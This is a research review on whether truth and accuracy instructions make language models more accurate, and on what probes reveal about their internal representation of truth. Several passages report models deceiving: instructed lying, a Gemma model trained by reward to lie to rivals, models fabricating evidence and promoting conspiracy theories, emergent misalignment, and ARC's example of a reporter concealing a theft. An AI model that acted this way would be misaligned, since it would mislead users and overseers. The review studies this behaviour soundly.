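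On one set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o changed about 44% of its correct answers after being shown a paragraph, averaged over three ways of presenting it. GPT-4o-mini changed about 75%. The researchers then added a warning that told the model to choose an answer "based on your own knowledge" if the paragraph seemed to contain incorrect information. In relative terms, the warning reduced switching by 69% in GPT-4o and 20% in GPT-4o-mini, which would leave rates of roughly 14% and 60%. It hardly affected switching in four smaller open models.

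The original instructions help explain why the warning had such a large effect on GPT-4o. They told the models to choose the correct answer "based on the document". A model that treats this as a comprehension test should pick the option the document supports, even if it would otherwise have answered correctly. The warning partly cancels that instruction, so it changes the task as well as drawing attention to accuracy. GPT-4o's low rate after the warning shows that it could often still produce its original answer, and its earlier switches were not necessarily changes in belief.

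Han and colleagues also compared four open models with versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Before that training, all four switched most often when the false paragraph appeared as the assistant's own words. Afterwards, three of the four switched most often when the user supplied it. False paragraphs from the user misled Llama-3-8B on 52% of the general-knowledge questions before the training and 77% after it. Training a model to follow instructions can make it more responsive to the user's mistakes as well as to warnings.

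The experiment could not measure whether the model could tell true documents from false ones, because all the documents were false. A model that ignored every document would have scored perfectly, since it could already answer the questions. In ordinary use, people supply documents because the model's knowledge may be missing or out of date, so ignoring a correct document would be an error.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, made the documents harder to reject. They had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles and fabricate evidence for them. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, a second looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the draft to remove those conflicts. Other models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

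GPT-5 gave the subtlest false claims an average rating of 1.94 without evidence, on the correct side of the scale. With unrefined drafts of false evidence, the average fell slightly to 1.72, so the drafts were evidently unconvincing. After three rounds of rewriting, the false evidence raised the average to 3.91, on the wrong side of the scale.

Step-by-step reasoning made matters worse. After three rounds of refinement, Qwen-turbo gave the subtlest claims an average rating of 4.05 with reasoning on and 3.36 with it off. Without evidence, the two ratings had been almost the same. This counts against the idea that a cue helps simply by making a model deliberate, because a model can use the extra reasoning to work out how coherent a false story is.

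Wan and colleagues tried to protect the models by placing a warning before each piece of evidence. A model read the evidence and wrote the warning, which described how the evidence might mislead. GPT-5's rating of the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, but only to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote them itself. GPT-4.1 had also fabricated the evidence, which may have made its misleading features easier for that model to describe.

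These warnings are much more specific than an accuracy prompt, and they may make a model suspicious of any evidence they accompany, whether honest or dishonest. The main experiment included only false claims, so the lower ratings could reflect this general suspicion. To show that a model can detect deceptive intent, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the fabricated evidence as supporting or opposing its claim, and it classified about 99% as supporting. But good evidence for a true claim also supports that claim, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 detected deceptive intent.

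The two studies also differ in what the models knew. Han and colleagues used only questions that each model had answered correctly, so it had relevant knowledge to rely on. Wan and colleagues used claims about news events that a model might be unable to check from memory, with evidence that human experts found credible in nearly nine cases out of ten. When a model lacks the knowledge to check a claim, it is not unreasonable for it to raise its belief in response to apparently credible evidence, and a warning to rely on its own knowledge helps little.

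### "Are you sure?" and "I don't know"

Users can also ask a model to reconsider after it has answered. Asking whether it is sure can imply that it is wrong, so the model may give up a correct answer without finding a mistake in it. The request may therefore be no safer than a warning, even though the model has a first answer it could keep.

Asking a model to check its answers can make them less accurate, as Huang and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to review their answers for problems and then improve them, without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. On questions about everyday common sense, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. Developers have since trained models to check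 their own work while they reason, so these figures may be a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

Asking a model to reconsider can lower its accuracy even if it is better than chance at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. On review, it changes six of its 20 wrong answers (30%) and eight of its 80 right ones (10%). Even if all six wrong answers become right, the score falls from 80 to 78. The model had four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken changes outweighed the corrections. On the mathematics problems, only 4.5% of GPT-4's initial answers were wrong, so review could have raised its accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points.

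Pressure from a user can have a similar effect. Han and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models first rejected false information but accepted it when the user repeated it or kept challenging them. The models could produce the right answer in those cases, since they had just given it.

Telling a model to say "I don't know" can only help if the model has some way of recognising which questions fall outside its knowledge. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, tested this on Pythia-12B, an older model whose training text is public. They searched that text to find which trivia questions it contained answers to, then told the model to answer each question or to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

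Pythia rarely declined to answer, and only 30% of the answers it gave were correct. The probabilities it assigned to its answers were almost the same whether or not the training text contained the answer, so they were little help in deciding when to decline. Showing the model related passages from its own training text helped more, raising the share of answerable questions it got right from 31% to 41%. That share rose to 55% when the model was also trained to use the passages and a trained classifier decided whether they contained an answer. With these additions, 63% of the answers it gave were correct.

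Pythia is a poor model for testing instructions, because its developers did not train it to follow them. Kusuma and colleagues also treat a question as answerable if the answer appears anywhere in the training text, though a model may not learn a fact that appears there only once or twice. Their result shows how a cue can fail when a model lacks a usable signal, but newer models may have a better one.

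AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, tests newer models on questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information. A carefully written instruction made models decline more often, which is an improvement only if they decline the right questions. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the instruction did not resolve the models' underlying difficulty with reasoning about uncertainty. As Chen, Lin and colleagues also note, training for step-by-step reasoning can make models worse at abstaining.

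### Truth and facts in persuasion

The goal of persuading someone can conflict with accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss British political issues with 76,977 people. Each model received one of eight sets of instructions on how to persuade. One set told it to focus on facts and evidence, which might seem likely to make it more accurate.

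The instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with the other instructions. GPT-4.5's rate fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. A language model with access to web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

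The instruction asked for facts but did not ask the models to be sure of them. GPT-4o made fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation without the instruction and more than 25 with it. If the numbers were exactly 10 and 25, accurate claims would have risen from about 8 to 16 and inaccurate ones from about 2 to 10. In signal detection terms, the instruction seems to have loosened GPT-4o's criterion for asserting things, the opposite of what happened to GPT-3 with the helpful prompt on TruthfulQA.

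In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence, and it was no more persuasive.

Telling a model directly to be truthful works much better. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In one experiment, GPT-4o was allowed to lie. In the next, it was instructed to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade.

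| | GPT-4o allowed to lie | GPT-4o told to be truthful |
|---|---|---|
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Change in belief after arguments for it (points out of 100) | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief after arguments against it | −12.9 | −11.0 |

Another language model with web access judged which claims were false. The instruction removed about three quarters of the false claims supporting conspiracy theories, without identifying them for GPT-4o. The average number of relevant factual claims per conversation hardly changed, from 12.6 to 12.0, so GPT-4o did not achieve this just by saying less and must have had some way of telling the false claims from the true ones.

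The instruction also made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting the theories, about nine in ten of which were false, but it remained almost as good at arguing against them. It attempted to promote the theory in 85% of the conversations where it was supposed to, down from 97%, but still argued against the theory in over 99% of conversations when its task was to do so. If the instruction had only made GPT-4o more reluctant to take sides, both kinds of argument should have become less effective.

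In many of the conversations where GPT-4o did not promote the theory, it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. People's belief fell by 14 points on average in these conversations. This is some of the clearest evidence that a truth cue can improve discrimination between true and false claims in what a model says. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the comparison is between separate experiments, and the model in the first was explicitly allowed to lie. A neutral instruction might have produced fewer falsehoods than that one did.

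GPT-4o made fewer false claims when told to be accurate, but it could still raise belief in a false theory by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. Belief in the theory rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of truth-constrained conversations with the most accurate claims. The instruction had asked for accurate arguments in support of a position, and GPT-4o could give many of these without giving a truthful picture overall.

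Some newer models need the instruction less than others. In a final experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 88% to 97% of conversations, and between 41% and 89% of their claims for it were false. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21%, and 3.6% of its claims were false. In most of the conversations where GPT-5.2 was supposed to support the theory, it argued against it, and people believed the theory less afterwards.

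## Does a truth instruction change what a model represents internally?

When a model's task is already to say whether a statement is true, telling it to be truthful barely changes its activations, while telling it to lie changes them a great deal. Truth cues change behaviour most in other tasks, such as deciding what to share or planning a lesson, but nobody appears to have recorded a model's activations during such a task with and without a cue. The existing evidence comes from probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, and it is often unclear whether a probe detects that a statement is true or which answer the model is about to give.

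### How to build a truth probe

A researcher starts with statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the model's activations at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word). Researchers often choose the last token because the model processes text from left to right, so only the activations there can reflect the whole statement.

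Each recording is a list of several thousand numbers, x. Logistic regression finds a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, so that

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The term w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Together the weights define a truth direction, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie along it.

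A probe has thousands of weights, so it can easily learn quirks of its training statements, such as which countries appear in the true ones. Researchers therefore test probes on new topics, for example by training them on statements about cities and inventors and testing them on statements about chemical elements. Accuracy also depends on the layer being probed, and in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) it was highest in the middle layers.

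Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, showed that a probe can work without labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and looked for a direction that gave the pair sensible probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻. Their method minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.0025.

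Averaged over five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This did not mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after), which suggested that a model can internally represent a correct answer that it does not give.

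Two details weaken that conclusion. Adding questions with correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so the extra text may have disrupted UnifiedQA without misleading it. The probe also kept its accuracy only on activations from the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. On activations from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop similar to that of the model's own answers.

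In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues looked for internal representations of honesty as well as truth. They paired true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and found the main direction in which the model's activations differed between the two instructions. In more than 90% of new examples, they could use this direction to tell which instruction the model had received.

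They also used the contrast to change answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat chose the true answer 35.9% of the time, and prompting models to be more truthful did not help. They then processed each question under "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and added the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's own activations. Accuracy rose to 54.0%. Without this addition, accuracy was 50.3% when they asked the model to describe how true each answer was, instead of checking which answer it gave the highest probability. The model evidently had information about these misconceptions that its usual answers did not reflect.

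An honesty direction of this kind is poor evidence that a truth cue improves access to facts. Researchers find it by contrasting honest and dishonest instructions, so it will respond to such instructions whether or not the model's access to facts changes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a version designed to ignore whether the statement is true. It leaves out the last five tokens, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not whether the next word is "largest" or "smallest".

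### Truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked seven models to label statements "True" or "False" under three different prompts. The neutral prompt asked only for an assessment. The truthful prompt told the model that it was honest and should assess the statement correctly, and the deceptive prompt told it that it was dishonest and should do so incorrectly. The table shows how often the answers were factually correct in four cases, including two of the largest differences between the neutral and truthful prompts.

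| Model and type of statement | Neutral | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, simple statements | 97.3% | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Mistral-7B, simple statements | 96.0% | 96.1% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, varied factual claims | 88.6% | 94.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, two claims joined by "and" | 78.3% | 60.7% | 48.9% |

In 39 of 49 comparisons, covering seven models and seven types of statement, accuracy with the truthful prompt was within three percentage points of accuracy with the neutral prompt. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, did worse with the truthful prompt on every type of statement. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the instruction to lie about simple statements.

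Long and colleagues also examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The average features were nearly the same under the truthful and neutral prompts. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers in identical proportions, stayed above 0.95 at every layer, and the two prompts shared more than 80% of the active features. Under the deceptive prompt, the features diverged sharply between about layers 10 and 16.

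The neutral prompt already asked whether each statement was true, so the truthful prompt added little. Accuracy prompts likewise do not help people who are already judging accuracy. The truthful and neutral prompts also called for the same answers, while the deceptive prompt called for the opposite ones. Some of the large shift under the deceptive prompt may therefore come from preparing a different answer, and the small shift under the truthful prompt does not show that truth cues are always weak. The averages could also be similar because changes in individual statements cancelled out.

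### Is the truth still there when a model lies?

Long and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations under each prompt, and the probes were accurate even when the model was told to lie. They conclude that "the model's factual signal is preserved" and suggest that deception comes from a late change in which word the model selects.

But they trained the probes to predict the answer the model was supposed to give, not whether the statement was true. Under the deceptive prompt these are always opposites, so reversing such a probe's output would turn it into a truth detector. Its accuracy shows that the model still has information about truth under this prompt, which it would need to give wrong answers reliably, but not that it represents the truth separately from the answer it is about to give.

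*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports the narrower claim. It used truth labels with one of Long and colleagues' methods to find a direction in Gemma-2-9B's activations that separated true from false statements under deceptive instructions with an AUC of 0.98. Finding information in a model's activations does not establish that it drives the model's behaviour.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a simple game to show how badly a probe can mislead. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot learn the difference between the true value and the answer required, because the two always match. With rivals they never match, so

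AUC for truth = 1 − AUC for the required answer

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the probe's average AUC for truth was 0.006, so it ranked the values almost perfectly backwards. But a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

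The second probe had more training examples, including labelled lies, so its success does not show how much the mixture alone helped. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have just found a copy of it. Even so, a reversed reading is not enough to show that a model no longer represents the truth.

Training a new probe for each prompt can also distort comparisons between instructions. Jayabahu tested 14 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and found that most of their apparent effect came from retraining the probe. In conversations with rivals, probes trained separately for each prompt had AUCs for truth from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe never scored below 0.875. On one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect in conversations with the ally.

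Training probes on more varied situations can make them more robust. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on true and false statements after telling the model to pretend to be dishonest, which separates what is true from what the user expects. Many existing probes failed, but one trained across all the domains in the study worked well in each.

### Conversations that reverse the reading

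Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on factual questions put to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and kept it fixed while the context changed. When the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe began to score false answers as more factual than true ones. They then trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, so that it had to identify true answers whichever answer the game required.

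Even the second probe reversed in longer conversations. The researchers gave Gemma transcripts of two conversations, each presented as if Gemma had taken part. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it praised the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some religious traditions) and eventually described itself as a god. The researchers then added yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and compared the probe's scores for the factual and non-factual answers. For questions about the subject of the conversation, the probe came to score the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

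The margin stayed positive for basic science questions, and Gemma's answers followed the same pattern. After that conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts.

The reversal seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Science fiction on similar themes changed the readings much less when the transcript presented it as a story the model had written for the user. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model adapts its representations to its current role and that its underlying knowledge probably has not changed.

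### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much less change when a model takes on a character. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B fifteen historical personas, including Charles Darwin and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they compared false statements the person would have believed with false statements the person would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves."

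Given only a written description of the character, Llama identified itself as that person in every test. The researchers scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. On Qwen, the description raised the scores of falsehoods the person would have believed by only 0.033 more than those of falsehoods the person would have rejected, and only 9 of the 15 personas showed any such difference. Llama showed the difference for all 15, but its scores for the two kinds of falsehood remained close.

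The researchers also changed the models through training. Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers in character. Open character training was more intensive and used a written account of the character's worldview, along with self-descriptions the model wrote in character. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many other areas. They then had each model state a false claim and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The table gives the results for Llama.

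| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, Llama usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, often while staying in character. After misalignment training, it defended false claims far more often, and the probe scored some of them as noticeably truer. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers tested the misaligned model on different claims. The misaligned model's 0.28 rise in probe score is for claims that denied atrocities or praised the people responsible, while the 56% also covers other subjects.

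The probe's scores also match the model's behaviour only roughly. Open character training made Llama defend false claims slightly more often than misalignment training did, but raised the probe score less than half as much. Across individual statements in the persona experiments, the correlation between the probe's score and whether the model defended the claim was only 0.21.

### How far do the two results conflict?

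The two studies differ in what they changed and in what they measured.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| What came before the test | A conversation in which the model had already made unusual claims | A description of a character, or training to play one |
| What the probe scored | "Yes" and "No" answers, many about the subject just discussed | Short statements about science and history |
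| Where researchers read the activations | At the "Yes" or "No", in the model's own turn | At the last token of the statement, in the user's turn |

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. Among the Gemma models, the readings changed most in the largest and very little in the smallest, but Llama 3.3 70B is larger than any of them. Whose turn contains the statement can't be the whole explanation either, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed statements in the model's turn. The exact token could still matter, because a "Yes" or "No" appears to be the model's answer, whereas the last word of a statement might belong to a claim it is only evaluating.

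The subject of the questions probably matters more. A description of Darwin does not mention the aether, so statements about the aether are closer to Lampinen and colleagues' general science questions, for which the readings held, than to questions about something the model has just asserted. Some of the conversation questions also lacked a settled answer, such as whether a language model has subjective experiences. But unusual subjects are not a full explanation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B at the first turn of a dialogue about short factual answers and then left it unchanged. The probe's readings moved with the answer the model kept.

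The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. Adopting a character seems to have little effect on how a model represents facts that nobody has mentioned, while arguing for a claim can reverse the probe's reading of that claim. Sturgeon and colleagues could test this by having the model defend the aether as Darwin for several turns before taking the reading.

In both studies, the effect of role-play was also fairly easy to undo. Sturgeon and colleagues' fine-tuned personas usually gave up a false claim after one challenge, and Lampinen and colleagues partly restored the probe's readings with one extra exchange. A lasting change in what the model treats as true should be harder to reverse.

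### Could a probe be reading something other than truth?

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann doubted early on that probes could reveal what a model believes. They repeated two early probing experiments and found that the probes failed on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", according to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). The probes still failed when the training data included negations.

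Their more general objection is harder to answer. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth they can be sure of, and most such statements are also widely believed and common in print. A probe could therefore learn to recognise what people commonly believe, what is likely to appear in text or what fits the surrounding passage, rather than what is true. Truth cues are most useful where a popular belief is false, and a probe that tracked popularity would give the wrong reading in those cases.

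Long and colleagues later partly answered the point about negation by training their probes on both positive and negated statements. The probes still worked to some extent on claims joined by "and" or "or", and on a wider range of factual claims. One of the two methods was unstable on Gemma-2-9B.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether their truth probe was only detecting what the character would say. They trained a separate probe that distinguished, with 95.2% accuracy, between falsehoods the character would believe and those they would reject. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the two probes detected different properties. The researchers acknowledge that the truth probe could still be detecting likelihood or coherence rather than truth.

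Showing that a model uses a truth direction would be more persuasive than showing that a probe can find one. Schouten and colleagues gave models a premise, such as a description of children playing in water, followed by the conclusion that the children were wet. They shifted the model's representation of the premise along the truth direction and measured how the probe's reading for the conclusion changed. Their results suggest that the direction affects how models draw conclusions. But their probes also responded to irrelevant context, so the reading could change after an instruction even if the model's assessment of the facts did not.

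In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein call it a "live hypothesis" that models represent truth, since tracking what is true could help a model predict text. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but still produced creatures that track the truth in some areas.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) inferred a degree of belief from some of a model's answers, without examining its activations, and used that estimate to predict the model's responses to new prompts. This worked well for highly capable models, which suggests that "belief" can be a useful description of their behaviour. However, a model that played a character consistently might be just as predictable, so the method may not distinguish belief from role-play.

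### Accuracy cues when the task is something else

The missing experiment would compare a model's activations with and without an accuracy cue while it does something other than judge truth. The nearest existing result comes from an exchange that Lampinen and colleagues added to the chakra conversation. In this exchange, written in advance, the user said that the model had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to review its responses and report anything problematic, and Gemma's reply criticised the earlier claims. The probe's margin for questions about chakras then moved substantially back towards the correct answers but remained negative.

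This hint was much stronger than an accuracy prompt, because it implied that something was wrong and came with a critique that identified the errors. It also revealed that the model was being tested. Unexpectedly, the margin for general science questions shrank too, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that playing the critic may have made the model less confident in general. That would be an internal change similar to the way warnings make models act more cautiously.

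Some probes use a follow-up question to detect lies. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models whether they had lied in their last message and trained a probe on the activations at the answer. The probe's median balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to lies and honest answers, was 0.82. Asking whether the model had been honest or whether its answer was truthful gave 0.79. These figures measure how well the probe detects lies, not whether the question changed how the model represented its earlier statement.

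A direct test could use tasks that presuppose a false claim, like the requests from students and teachers in which models often leave errors uncorrected. Researchers would train one probe on varied contexts, keep it fixed, and apply it to the activations at the claim with and without the cue. If the probe already scored the claim as false without the cue, and only the model's response changed, the cue would have affected how the model used information it already had. If the probe separated true claims from false ones better with the cue, the cue would have changed the representation itself.

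The test would also need tasks built on true claims, to check whether the cue lowers the probe's scores for all statements, not just false ones. A persona prompt had that effect in one of Sturgeon and colleagues' analyses, although the probe was unreliable at the layer they used.

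## Do such cues reveal what a model knows or produce a performance of accuracy?

Language models hold facts that their ordinary answers leave out, and changing the prompt can bring some of them out. It is less clear that the words about truth cause this. Unrelated text sometimes has a similar effect, and warnings can make a model cautious without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. A model may also treat a request for accuracy as a sign that it is being tested.

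### Three explanations and their predictions

A truth cue might make a model's answers more accurate through retrieval, by leading the model to use relevant information that it already held but would not otherwise have used in the task. If so, the model should improve mainly on claims that it judges correctly when asked directly. It should also discriminate better between true and false claims, and the improvement should carry over from what it writes to what it does.

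According to the computation hypothesis, the cue makes the model do extra checks, such as whether the dates in a story are consistent. If so, the gain in accuracy should grow when the model can reason in writing before it answers, and vanish when it must answer immediately.

According to the performance hypothesis, the cue makes the model adopt a careful manner. The model hedges more and rejects more claims of every kind, so its criterion becomes stricter while its ability to discriminate true claims from false ones stays about the same. It also rejects true claims that look odd, because a cautious writer would doubt them, and it changes what it says more than what it does.

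An invented experiment shows how these predictions differ. A model picks entertaining stories for a newsletter from 100 true stories, 20 of which sound odd, and 100 false ones. When researchers ask directly whether each story is true, the model answers yes for 90 of the true stories and 15 of the false ones, so it can tell most of them apart. The table shows how many stories it recommends with and without a cue. The last column shows how many false stories it sends to subscribers when it has a tool for doing so.

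| | True stories recommended | Odd true stories recommended | False stories recommended | d′ | c | False stories sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 50 |
| Retrieval | 72 | 13 | 34 | 1.00 | −0.09 | 34 |
| Computation, answering at once | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 50 |
| Computation, after reasoning | 72 | 13 | 34 | 1.00 | −0.09 | 34 |
| Performance | 42 | 2 | 32 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 48 |

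If the model always reasons before answering, retrieval and computation give the same results, so the researchers would also have to test it without reasoning. Performance removes 18 false stories and retrieval only 16, so performance would look better in a study that counted only false stories. But performance also removes 18 true stories, including eight of the ten odd ones that the model recommended before, and d′ hardly changes. The model also still sends subscribers almost as many false stories as before.

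The researchers could also check which false stories the model stops recommending after the cue. If the cue makes the model retrieve what it knows, the model should mostly drop stories that it called false when asked directly, and keep recommending any that it believed.

Real results could easily fall between these rows. A cue might make a model perform accuracy by writing like a fact-checker. Because fact-checkers give reasons before a verdict, the model may then do more computation and write down a fact that shows whether the claim is true. Performance alone can also raise d′ if the model avoids stories written like fake news. Researchers can guard against this by including falsehoods in sober prose and truths that sound absurd. The digital-twin experiment included absurd truths, but they all appeared under the names of reputable news organisations.

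### What the model knows and what a person would believe

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described a more general form of this problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. The report's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Researchers want to ask the system whether the diamond is safe, so they train an extra component, called a reporter, to answer questions. They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer.

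Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates the system's information into plain language. The other predicts what a person would believe after watching the camera footage. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, for instance because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. In that case, the system may have information about the theft, but the second reporter will still answer that the diamond is safe.

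Most tests of truth cues share a weakness. Fact-checkers decide which headlines are false, so a model can get a perfect score by predicting what a careful, well-informed person would think. Paying people for correct answers raised a related problem, because someone can report an official figure without believing it. Imitating a careful person may be enough for everyday use, because careful people are usually right. The difference between imitating them and reporting what the model knows matters when the model has information that people lack, or when even careful people share a mistake.

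### Choosing an honest character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that people should understand a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out a related theory, the persona selection model, on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. A one-line summary there describes Anthropic's Claude as "something like a character in an AI-generated story". On this theory, a model first learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The conversation also influences which character appears, so an instruction to be honest would work by selecting an honest character.

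*R²A* (2026) expresses the theory as an equation. In simplified form, with z standing for a character,

P(response | task, cue) = Σ P(z | task, cue) × P(response | task, z)

The sum runs over all the characters the model might adopt. Suppose there are only two, a fact-checker who corrects 90% of false claims and an obliging helper who corrects 20%. Without a cue, the model acts as the fact-checker 30% of the time and corrects 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of false claims. If a cue raises the fact-checker's share to 70%, the correction rate rises to 69%, although the cue adds no knowledge and leaves each character's correction rate unchanged.

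On this theory, a performance of accuracy can also retrieve what a model knows. A model can play a knowledgeable fact-checker convincingly only by supplying real facts, so choosing that character is one way to get at its knowledge. It matters whether the character draws on the model's best information or only on what such a person would typically believe, which is the difference between the Alignment Research Center's two reporters.

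Some evidence suggests the Assistant has a lot in common with other characters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on stories about human characters, and some of the characters' traits transferred to the Assistant, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant was like. The Assistant's character can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the activations of Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from those typical of the Assistant while the model talked to a simulated user in emotional distress. If an honesty instruction works by selecting a character, its effect might also fade during a conversation.

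The Assistant may still be more than one role among many. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) notes that some models trained as assistants can recognise text they have written, while models without that training cannot. The persona theory is also hard to refute, because almost any response to a cue would fit some imaginable character. To test the theory, researchers need to identify the character independently of the answers they want to explain.

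### Facts that models hold but do not express

Retrieval is possible only if models know more than they ordinarily express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by looking at how well a model ranks possible answers to a question. They paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculated

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

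The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it generates a given answer, or from a probe that reads the model's activations. If the probe gives a higher K than any output-based score, the researchers say that the model has hidden knowledge.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer ranked higher in only three pairs when answers were ranked by the probability that Gemma-2-9B would write them, in five when the researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether it was true, and in all eight when they used the probe.

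The full test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and the researchers trained the probe on other questions. Across three models, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama-3-8B, so models differ greatly in how much of their knowledge is missing from their outputs. All three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the gap may be different in much larger ones.

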